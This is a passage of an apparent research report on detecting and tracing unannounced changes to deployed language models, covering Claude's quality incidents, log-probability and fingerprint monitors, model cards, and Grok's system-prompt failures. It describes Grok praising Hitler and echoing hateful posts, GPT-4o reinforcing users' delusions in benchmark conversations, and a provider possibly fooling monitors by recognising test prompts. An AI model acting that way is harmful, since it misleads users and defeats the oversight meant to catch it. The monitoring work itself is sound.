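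### Why diagnosis took weeks

In 2025, Anthropic began deploying a fix for the routing error 30 days after the error started. In 2026, it began looking into complaints in early March and removed the last of the three causes on April 20. Both times, the early reports looked like the ordinary complaints that any popular product gets.

The overlap between the 2025 bugs made them harder to diagnose. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which looked to Anthropic like random, inconsistent degradation. When complaints jumped on August 29, its engineers did not at first suspect that day's routine load-balancing change. They knew complaints were rising online but had no clear way to connect them to particular recent changes. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited which conversations they could read, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

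Evaluations did not help much in either year. Anthropic thinks its tests missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can still pass a test that grades only the final result. Small declines are also hard to tell from noise. On a hypothetical benchmark of 500 tasks that a model passes 70% of the time, the difference between two independent runs of the same system has a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, so a 3-point drop in one run would mean very little. The result for the length limit is better evidence because it appeared for two models, but the evaluation was one of several, and Anthropic did not publish its size.

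The deletion bug was hard to find because Anthropic's staff and customers were running different configurations. An internal experiment with message queuing made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change in how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The faulty code had already passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests, and the bug appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour. Engineers took more than a week to find the root cause. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and the related code it needed for context, the reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

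Outsiders had less information. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that Claude had become more likely to start editing before doing its research. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a version of the analysis posted by benvanik (2026), linked the decline to a February change that hid Claude's reasoning from the screen. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, replied in a post preserved under the username bcherny that the change affected only the display, not the reasoning itself.

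The audit was right that something was wrong, and the symptoms it reported fit the causes that Anthropic later confirmed. But the timing it relied on was weak evidence for a cause, because most of the detailed logs from January, before the supposed decline, had been lost, and the hidden reasoning was a change that outsiders happened to be able to see. A dated list of every change to the product would have given the audit other possible causes to test.

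Without such a list, users cannot check the company's account of what happened, and many did not believe it. Fortune (2026) reported that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response and that several had canceled their subscriptions. In both postmortems Anthropic denied degrading its models on purpose, and in the 2025 one it specifically ruled out server load as a reason. Nothing in the evidence contradicts that. But *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the company withdrew a policy that had quietly limited Claude Fable 5 for researchers using it to create competing models. A user who gets worse answers has no obvious way to tell such a restriction from a fault.

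Anthropic's remedies address several of these problems. After the 2025 faults, it promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. In 2026, it promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, run a broad set of tests for each model on every system prompt change, and gradually roll out changes that might reduce intelligence. A gradual rollout provides a natural comparison group, like the server pools, but it helps with diagnosis only if the logs record which group each conversation was in.

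### Other cloud services

Two studies of Microsoft's incident files suggest that Anthropic's difficulties are common, and that faults automated monitors miss are easy to undercount. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents between June 2020 and February 2024. Customers or engineers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. The generative AI incidents also took about 70% longer to mitigate on average. Part of the gap may exist because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

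Among the severe cases the researchers studied in depth, 14.5% were "invalid inference", meaning that the service returned a result without any error, but the content was bad or a content filter had malfunctioned. Their main categories of root cause are infrastructure, configuration, code bugs, incorrect use by customers, and operators' mistakes, and do not include a change of weights. The same symptom could have any of several causes. Gibberish, for instance, sometimes came from a faulty chip.

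*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 severe incidents at a Microsoft service between April and June 2025. Automated systems detected about 74% of them before any customer reported them. The study assigns all 156 to an HTTP error code, which a server sends when a request fails and which monitors can easily count. Invalid outputs caused by misconfiguration made up only about 3% of the total. A server that puts a Thai word into an English answer normally reports success, so the low share could mean either that faults like Anthropic's are rare at Microsoft or that they seldom reach the files the researchers used.

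### What a weights identifier would have missed

A reliable identifier for the weights would have had one clear use in these episodes, ruling out a secret change of model. It would have stayed the same through the output corruption, the compiler fault and the lower effort setting. It might have changed during the routing error, because Anthropic did not say whether its long-context servers ran the same checkpoint as its ordinary ones. If the checkpoints differed, an identifier attached to each response would have exposed the error, which the name "Sonnet 4" could not do.

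In 2025, telling good answers from bad ones required knowing the platform, the type of chip, the server pool, the version of the sampling code and, for the top-k bug, the batch size. In 2026, it required knowing the version of Claude Code, the effort level actually sent and the text of the system prompt. One session can also involve several sets of weights. InfoQ cites users who found that Claude Code was handing tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected. They could see this only in detailed logs.

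A list of versions and settings would not have been enough to catch the deletion bug. On April 2, two colleagues could have been using Opus 4.6 with the same version of Claude Code, the same prompt and medium effort. If one of them left a session idle for 70 minutes, every later request in that session would include an instruction to discard all but the latest block of reasoning, and Claude would keep losing track of why it was doing what it was doing. To see the difference, an investigator would need a log of each request as Claude Code sent it.

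## Detecting unannounced changes from outside

When Anthropic's customers suspected that Claude had gotten worse, they had little beyond their own sessions to test this with. Outsiders can get better evidence by sending a model the same prompts at different times and checking whether the answers differ by more than chance. Researchers have compared versions of ChatGPT's models this way since 2023, and newer methods are cheap enough to monitor almost 200 commercial services at once.

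### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. Many users already believed that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 to save money, and the study seemed to confirm this.

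The study compared March and June versions that OpenAI sold as separate snapshots. It shows what a user could have experienced when an alias moved from one to the other, but it did not detect an unannounced change to a model.

The results also don't show that GPT-4 had lost much ability. The June version tended to wrap its programs in formatting marks, which look tidy in a chat window but stop the program from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, GPT-4's success rate was 52% for the March version and 70% for the June version.

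*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* found a similar problem with the prime-number test. The first version of the study used 500 prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always answered "composite". Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites, and the drop in accuracy from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from this mixed set.

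The two findings are compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, which make up only about one in twenty of the composites in the range that Chen and colleagues sampled. The March version could recognize even numbers and multiples of five as composite, but it seems to have defaulted to "prime" when there was no easy clue. The June version labeled nearly every number composite. It also no longer worked through the problem in steps, although prompted to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

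Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behavior (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) changes behavior much more easily than capability. They add that this distinction does little to help a developer whose product has stopped working. Software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have failed more often in June, even though the code was better. OpenAI acknowledged that July that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", as quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

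In one part of the study, Chen and colleagues anticipated later methods by giving each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice. Answers differed on 2.8% of the questions between two runs of the March version, 7.0% between two runs of the June version, and 27% between the March and June versions. The first two figures let a reader estimate how much of the third was due to sampling.

### Comparing whole answers

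A benchmark needs questions with checkable answers, and it detects a model change only if its score changes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead tests whether two sets of answers come from the same probability distribution. The test does not depend on whether the answers are correct.

The tester first collects several answers to each of a set of prompts from a reference, such as a copy of the model on the tester's own computer, and several more from the API. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The test then combines three averages:

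$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

Here $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity of two reference answers, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ that of two API answers, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ that of one answer from each source. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If the API runs the same model in the same way, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average but answers from different sources match in only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. The tester repeats the calculation many times with both sets drawn from the reference to learn how large a value chance alone produces.

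In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected altered models a median of 77.4% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. All of them offered versions of Llama, whose weights anyone can download, so the researchers could compare each endpoint with Meta's original. Eleven of the 31 gave a different distribution of answers from the original. Running one set of prompts on an endpoint cost less than a dollar.

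The choice of prompts mattered, as it had with the primes. Three of the 11 endpoints passed on Wikipedia text and failed only on coding tasks or general instructions. The size of the difference is also hard to interpret. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but that doesn't mean Perplexity had substituted another model. Its answers were unusually similar to one another, which a different sampling setting could also produce. Together AI, meanwhile, had disclosed that it quantized models, yet its endpoints passed every test. (Liang co-founded that company, but the researchers shared nothing with any provider before publication.)

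A pass therefore means only that the test found no difference on the prompts it used. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) includes the same caution. The paper applied the test to "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer other companies' official models, and distinguished one service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI's.

With a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, outsiders have no original to compare the API with. They can only compare the API's current outputs with its earlier ones, which requires sampling it repeatedly.

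### One token an hour

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to do this, using the log probabilities that some APIs return with each token. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely candidates. A fall in a token's probability from 61% to 45%, for example, is hard to see in a few answers but obvious in its log probability. However, log probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, as GPT-4.1's did.

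Their method averages out the fluctuation. The tester sends "x", requests a single token in reply and records the log probabilities of the top candidates, of which providers return between 5 and 20. The tester repeats this several times in each of two periods. If a token is missing from one reply's list, it gets the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher. The tester then averages each token's log probability within each period and calculates

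$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens seen and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s averages in the two periods.

Suppose a tester collects four replies on Monday and four on Friday, and only three tokens ever appear in the lists:

| Token | Monday average | Friday average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
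| Hello | −0.50 (61%) | −0.80 (45%) | 0.30 |
| It | −1.60 (20%) | −1.10 (33%) | 0.50 |
| The | −3.00 (5.0%) | −3.10 (4.5%) | 0.10 |

$S$ is the average of the last column, 0.30. A permutation test shows whether chance could easily produce a value that large. The tester pools the eight replies, splits them at random into two groups of four, and recalculates $S$, repeating the split many times. If nothing changed between Monday and Friday, the day labels are arbitrary, and plenty of random splits will give 0.30 or more.

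Suppose, though, that the replies within each day were almost identical. Swapping one Monday reply for one Friday reply then halves $S$ to about 0.15, and swapping two brings it close to zero. Eight replies can be split into a first and a second group of four in 70 ways, and only the original split and the same split with the groups reversed reach 0.30. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, so at the usual 5% threshold the tester would conclude that something had changed.

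To test their method's accuracy, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding noise. They compared it with model equality testing and with 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark. They rated each method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. Guessing would have an AUC of 0.5.

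| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume one round of queries an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. The first two intervals overlap, so the algebra questions may be about as accurate, but they cost more than 2,000 times as much. Model equality testing did worse than in Gao and colleagues' simulations, probably because many of these alterations were tiny. Log probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But the largest of the five models had only 8 billion parameters, and outsiders can't make altered copies of a closed commercial model to repeat the experiment.

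Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints from seven providers.

For these alerts, they compared each run of 24 hourly replies with the next 24. Instead of using the permutation test, they reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The change in the Monday and Friday example would not have qualified. This rule limits false alarms but probably missed many small changes, so OpenAI may have changed some of its 19 endpoints even though none triggered an alert. OpenAI's own "system_fingerprint" field suggests that changes do occur. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026)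 observed the field 69,600 times across six model names and judged none of them stable enough to identify a configuration.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the rate of change was also higher. The seven providers that mainly serve open-weight models had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about one per endpoint per year. Azure, OpenAI and xAI together had three in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about one per endpoint every four years. Anyone can check a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, but that doesn't help users whose provider keeps adjusting how it runs the model.

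The researchers had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

### Newer monitors

Most APIs don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how to detect changes without them using "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, the first token varies between the two because of rounding differences. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing.

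Border inputs are easy to find. The researchers sent very short prompts three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found border inputs this way for 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried. On a benchmark of altered models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. At that price, the best competing method that used only output tokens reached 0.61.

They also watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. They could fully explain one of these from a public source. According to Together AI's changelog, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on January 29, 2026. Together had announced the change, but a developer who relied on the "v0.3" in the name and didn't read the changelog would have missed it.

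A monitor that runs a test every four hours, with a 5% false alarm rate per test, would report a nonexistent change about twice a week. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses this by accumulating evidence across tests and declaring a change only when the total passes a threshold. Each test, or fingerprint, takes 800 short requests. In controlled trials, the system detected a change of model, version, serving software or quantization at the next fingerprint, but it took 18 fingerprints to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

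In November 2025, monitoring of one version of the open-weight model Kimi K2 at several providers showed no changes at the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer. DeepInfra's endpoint set off an alert at nearly every fingerprint. Such an endpoint may be permanently variable rather than constantly changing, since a provider that spreads requests across different kinds of machine could produce the same pattern. In December, another provider, Parasail, gave a rare confirmation of an alert, replying that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

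These monitors test for any difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures specific tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests or seeking more resources than a task needs, and calculates the smallest change its test could reliably detect. Kaplan sampled every model twice to measure how much two readings of the same system differ. For the self-interest questions, the 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

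Kaplan then fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its rate of acceptable answers about self-interest was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a copy trained only on good advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. Kaplan induced this drift deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often providers' updates cause similar drift. But someone who tests only with reasoning on could miss a change that appears once a provider or user turns reasoning down.

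### ChatGPT and its API

All of this monitoring relies on APIs, while most people who report harm from ChatGPT used the app or website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested both the API and the chat website in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of interface and model (GPT-4o or GPT-5). Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracies or grand theories, or who showed signs of mania. In the website tests, research assistants copied each message across by hand.

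Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for four negative behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming things down, changing the subject and referring the user to help). They rated each instance's strength from 1 to 3. The table shows the research assistants' average total per turn, with standard errors in parentheses.

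| Model and interface | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, website | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, website | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

The gap between interfaces is large compared with the errors for GPT-4o. Someone who tested only the API would have concluded the model was considerably worse than the one people were using. The interfaces differ much less for GPT-5. The gap in negative behavior is well within the noise, and the gap in positive behavior is less than twice its standard error.

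OpenAI describes the API names that the researchers used, chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest, as matching the models in ChatGPT, but GPT-4o referred users to help about 40 times as often on the website as through the API. The website may have added a different system prompt, filters or routing. Memory is an unlikely cause of the difference because the researchers used temporary chats. Routing is a plausible cause because OpenAI's router could move sensitive GPT-4o conversations to another model, which may have referred users to help more often. The researchers had no way to check whether another model wrote any of the replies.

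They also compared their API results from early October 2025 with results from mid-August for the same two model names. For gpt-5-chat-latest, negative behaviors outnumbered positive ones by roughly ten to one in August, but in October positive ones were ahead by a similar order of magnitude.

The two runs were not identical. The August conversations came from the original run of Spiral-Bench, the benchmark on which Kirgis and colleagues based their own test. For the comparison, the researchers kept only the 14 opening prompts that both runs shared. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations. The research assistants graded only the October set, where they put the ratio of positive to negative lower, at 2.6 to 1. The October scoring scheme dropped one of the original nine categories, claims of consciousness. The simulated user may also have changed. The researchers identify it only as Kimi K2,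 and a new version, Kimi-K2-0905, came out between the two runs.

None of these differences is likely to explain the reversal. The missing category would have had to account for over 90% of the negative behavior in August. More importantly, results for chatgpt-4o-latest stayed roughly the same from August to October, although its testing procedure changed in the same ways. The best explanation is that something behind the GPT-5 name changed. OpenAI says the gpt-5-chat-latest alias follows ChatGPT, so it would have broken no promise by making such a change, but any safety result published under that name in August would have been obsolete by October.

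### From an alert to an explanation

Coverage is still incomplete. When Chauvin and colleagues queried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, only 23% returned log probabilities. Providers can also make monitoring more expensive, intentionally or not. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. One-token queries stopped working there but still worked on OpenAI's own API. A provider could also hide a change by recognizing the test prompt "x" and returning old results, but the researchers report no sign of this.

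Monitors are also poorly suited to faults that affect a small share of traffic. Claude's routing error in 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests. At that rate, an hourly query would reach a faulty server about once in five days, and the average over 24 replies would barely change. A monitor that checks only the first token can also miss a change that shortens long answers, because the first token may stay the same.

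When a monitor detects a change, the signal alone can't identify the cause, because new weights, a new system prompt and a new graphics chip can all shift the same probabilities. In small manual tests, ordinary randomness can also look like a change. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, and describes this as a possible sign of a silent infrastructure change. But the study ran each prompt only three to five times. If Sonnet 4 made that mistake in one run out of five, it would still pass all five runs about a third of the time.

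A real change may also be harmless. In one of the 37 cases that Chauvin and colleagues found, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had adjusted how it converts tokens to text. On the coding tasks that Gao and colleagues used, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Determining whether a change contributed to a particular injury takes separate tests, using prompts that resemble what the injured person typed.

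An investigator can use a monitor that compares 24-hour windows to date a sudden change to within about a day, close enough to look for a matching entry in the provider's changelog, as happened with Together AI. But the monitor has to have been running before the incident. An outsider who starts sampling after the daughter's complaint about Harbor 3 has nothing to compare the results with, unless someone else saved the model's earlier answers.

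## Model cards, release notes and published prompts

An outsider who knows when a model's behavior changed can look for the cause in the documents its developer publishes. Most of these describe a release, covering the new model's purpose, test scores and improvements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (the company behind the chatbot Grok) all publish long descriptions of their releases, but none publishes a full history of what ran, when and for whom.

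### What a system card identifies

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted each card to open with basic details, including the model's date, its version and how that version differs from earlier ones. One purpose was to let people connect known bugs to the right version.

Cards have since grown longer, mainly because they include more test results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than 200 pages, and OpenAI's for GPT-5 has 40. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro compares the model's refusal rates with those of Gemini 3 Pro, and xAI's card for Grok 4.1 includes tests of malicious requests in several languages.

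*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies on what they disclose about models after launch, using 29 questions about public documents and ordinary API access. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names the tested model by an identifier that a customer can call. In the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic states that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, but some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores among several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. Those scores are useful for deciding whether a release is safe enough, but they don't describe the snapshot that customers got.

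OpenAI's GPT-5 card calls the tested models gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers can call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't connect that name to either model. The Raines took their test results for "GPT-4o" from the same card.

Abraham and Bucknall also looked for a way to confirm from outside that the model behind an API is the one in the safety report, and found none at any of the nine companies. This standard is hard to meet because the version name in a response is only the provider's claim. An investigator who trusts that claim needs only the same exact name in the card and in the response. Anthropic comes close to this for API customers, and the other companies could match it by adding a line to each card.

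Rerunning a card's tests could also show whether its results still apply, but the terms of service of six of the nine companies, including all four compared here, may prevent this. Their terms restrict using their models to build competing products, which could plausibly cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall counted any such clause against a company, so the six companies don't necessarily forbid outside tests outright.

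Cards sometimes change after launch. OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-5 card about sensitive conversations. xAI used its Grok 4.1 card to correct an error in its earlier reporting, so anyone reading only the older document would miss the correction. Six of the nine companies repeat their safety tests for major releases, but that gives little assurance about updates that kept the same model name, like those to GPT-4o.

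### Comparative scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Eight concern a model's release, including whether the developer has a changelog and a protocol for versioning and retiring models. The table shows the release scores beside those of Abraham and Bucknall.

| Company | Name of the tested model in its card | *Silent Updates* score (of 37) | Index release score (of 8) | Versioning protocol |
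|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Variant names, such as gpt-5-main | 23 | 5 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Final released snapshot, with exceptions | 20 | 6 | Yes |
| Google | Family name, such as Gemini 3 Pro | 18 | 7 | Yes |
| xAI | Family name | 15 | 4 | No |

The two rankings put OpenAI and Google in opposite order, mainly because they measure different things. The release score also includes points for a product roadmap, risk thresholds and terms of use. OpenAI and Google both earn the points for a changelog and a versioning protocol, so the gap between them on that score comes from other items. The *Silent Updates* score is more relevant to traceability, but one person assigned the points (a co-author then audited the evidence), and a lead of two or three points is too small to mean much.

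### Changelogs and retirement dates

All 13 developers in the index get the point for having a changelog, which is awarded regardless of what the changelog contains. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of the nine companies they studied keep one, and most record new models and price changes. Only three or four (the paper's text and its count disagree) describe changes in the behavior of existing models, and two flag changes relevant to safety. OpenAI's thin note on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was therefore not unusual.

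Companies document chatbot versions less thoroughly than API versions. Seven of the nine companies offer both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses at a given time. Only Mistral, a French developer, includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog. OpenAI publishes separate release notes for ChatGPT, which the score for this question doesn't reflect, but they rarely give a model name that a developer could use in an API call.

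Incidents can still be traced when a model is known only by an alias, if the provider dates each switch. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases in 19 months. A complaint that names only deepseek-chat could involve any of the ten. If the date of the conversation is known, investigators can use DeepSeek's release notes to narrow it to one, or to two if the conversation took place near a switch. Only two of the nine companies publish a central list of which snapshot each alias points to. These lists show current targets, so they help with an old incident only if someone has saved earlier copies.

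Deprecation pages list the models a provider will retire. The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave credit for a policy that explained what deprecation meant and what users should do about it. Investigators can use these pages to find the date after which a model can no longer have answered anyone on that provider's platform, but the model may still be available elsewhere. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until September 10. If someone reported harm from Claude 3 Haiku that June, Anthropic's page would make the report look mistaken, though the model could have been running on Bedrock.

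Hosting services can also change a model's configuration. Microsoft's Azure by default adds content filters that OpenAI's API lacks, so the same GPT-5 snapshot can behave differently on the two services. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven hosting services and found that only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

The most exact version names they found are at Replicate, another host. It labels each deployment with a hash, a string computed from the contents of the files that changes when the files change. A tester who records the hash can call the same version later. The hash identifies which files ran, but not the chip or the batch. Replicate's use of hashes shows that a company can offer such a label on a commercial service.

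None of these documents provides exposure. Wan and colleagues found that no company gives detailed figures for how much people use its main model.

### Three changes to Grok's prompt

In 2025, xAI traced three public failures to Grok's system prompt. The company responded by publishing its prompts, so Grok is a good test of how much a public prompt archive can establish.

In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok 3, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok would display its prompt, and VentureBeat credits the discovery to a user who posted screenshots of it. A chatbot's account of its own prompt is weak evidence because it can omit or invent text, but xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this instruction. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed an employee who had made the change without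 asking anyone, and said that xAI had reversed it once people pointed it out. eWeek reported that he also said code reviewers had missed the change. The Decoder (2025) reported the instruction by February 23, but Babuschkin's explanation did not establish when it had taken effect.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies to users who had tagged it in unrelated posts on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt on May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. "PST", directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not quote the instruction. The change bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white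 genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised stricter review and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

That week Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI did not clarify whether this came from the same change. Grok's replies on X are public and timestamped, so if xAI had published exactly when the alteration began and ended, anyone could have checked whether the altered prompt was live when Grok posted them. Even the starting time, 3:15 a.m. "PST", is uncertain by an hour, because California was on daylight time in May and 3:15 PST would be 4:15 a.m. local time if xAI meant it literally.

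The worst outputs came on July 8, when the bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the next day that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's fuller account, which attributes the outputs to an update to "an upstream code path" on July 7 at about 11 p.m. Pacific time. The update restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on July 8. xAI identified the lines responsible by removing instructions and testing the results. They included a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread instead of refusing to engage with them.

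| 2025 | Change began | Change ended | xAI's explanation | Prompt in the public repository at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Unclear; users had found it by February 23 | Unclear | An employee acted without approval | No repository yet |
| May | May 14, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific | Unclear; the outputs lasted a few hours | Someone bypassed review | No repository yet |
| July | July 7, about 11 p.m. Pacific | July 8, about 3 p.m. | A code update revived old instructions | At least one of the lines was missing |

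xAI had promised in May to publish its prompts, so the July failure should have been the one that outsiders could follow. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of the published prompts for the line about political correctness and found that it had never been there. If xAI's explanation is right, someone who consulted the repository to explain a reply from the morning of July 8 would have found the wrong prompt.

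The most likely reason is that the repository held xAI's prompt files, while the fault was in the code that assembled the final instructions. xAI called the revived lines "deprecated", so they may also have predated the repository, which was less than two months old.

A week later the repository worked as intended, and outsiders could read xAI's explanation of two faults alongside the exact text added in response. Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) links xAI's explanation to the posted change, which included a new line telling Grok to base its responses on independent analysis.

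### Which prompt was live at a given minute?

Suppose a user gets a harmful answer from Grok's website at 2:10 p.m., and the repository shows one version of the prompt from 11 a.m. and another from 4 p.m. The 11 a.m. version may not be the one that produced the answer, because the times only show when xAI saved or posted the text. In the July 15 case, xAI announced that it had changed the prompts and had shared the details. If it also changed the prompt before sharing it here, the 4 p.m. version could already have been running at 2:10. Willison described the repository as manually updated and urged xAI to update it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

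The system prompt also depends on which product the user was using. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies, lists separate prompts in the repository for Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X, a feature that explains posts, and text that xAI adds to requests through its API. It also misdates the February incident to 2024, a year early. Chauvin and colleagues cite the three Grok incidents as a reason to monitor models from outside, though their API monitor would have missed a change confined to the bot on X.

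Even the right file may differ from the text that the model received. xAI's GitHub page, which still listed the repository in September 2026, gives the repository's main language as Jinja. Jinja is a language for writing templates, with blanks that software fills in and conditions that it checks for each request. Two people could therefore get different instructions from the same file. To reconstruct either prompt, an investigator would need the values used, any test group the account belonged to, and a record of anything added by other code, which is where the July fault arose.

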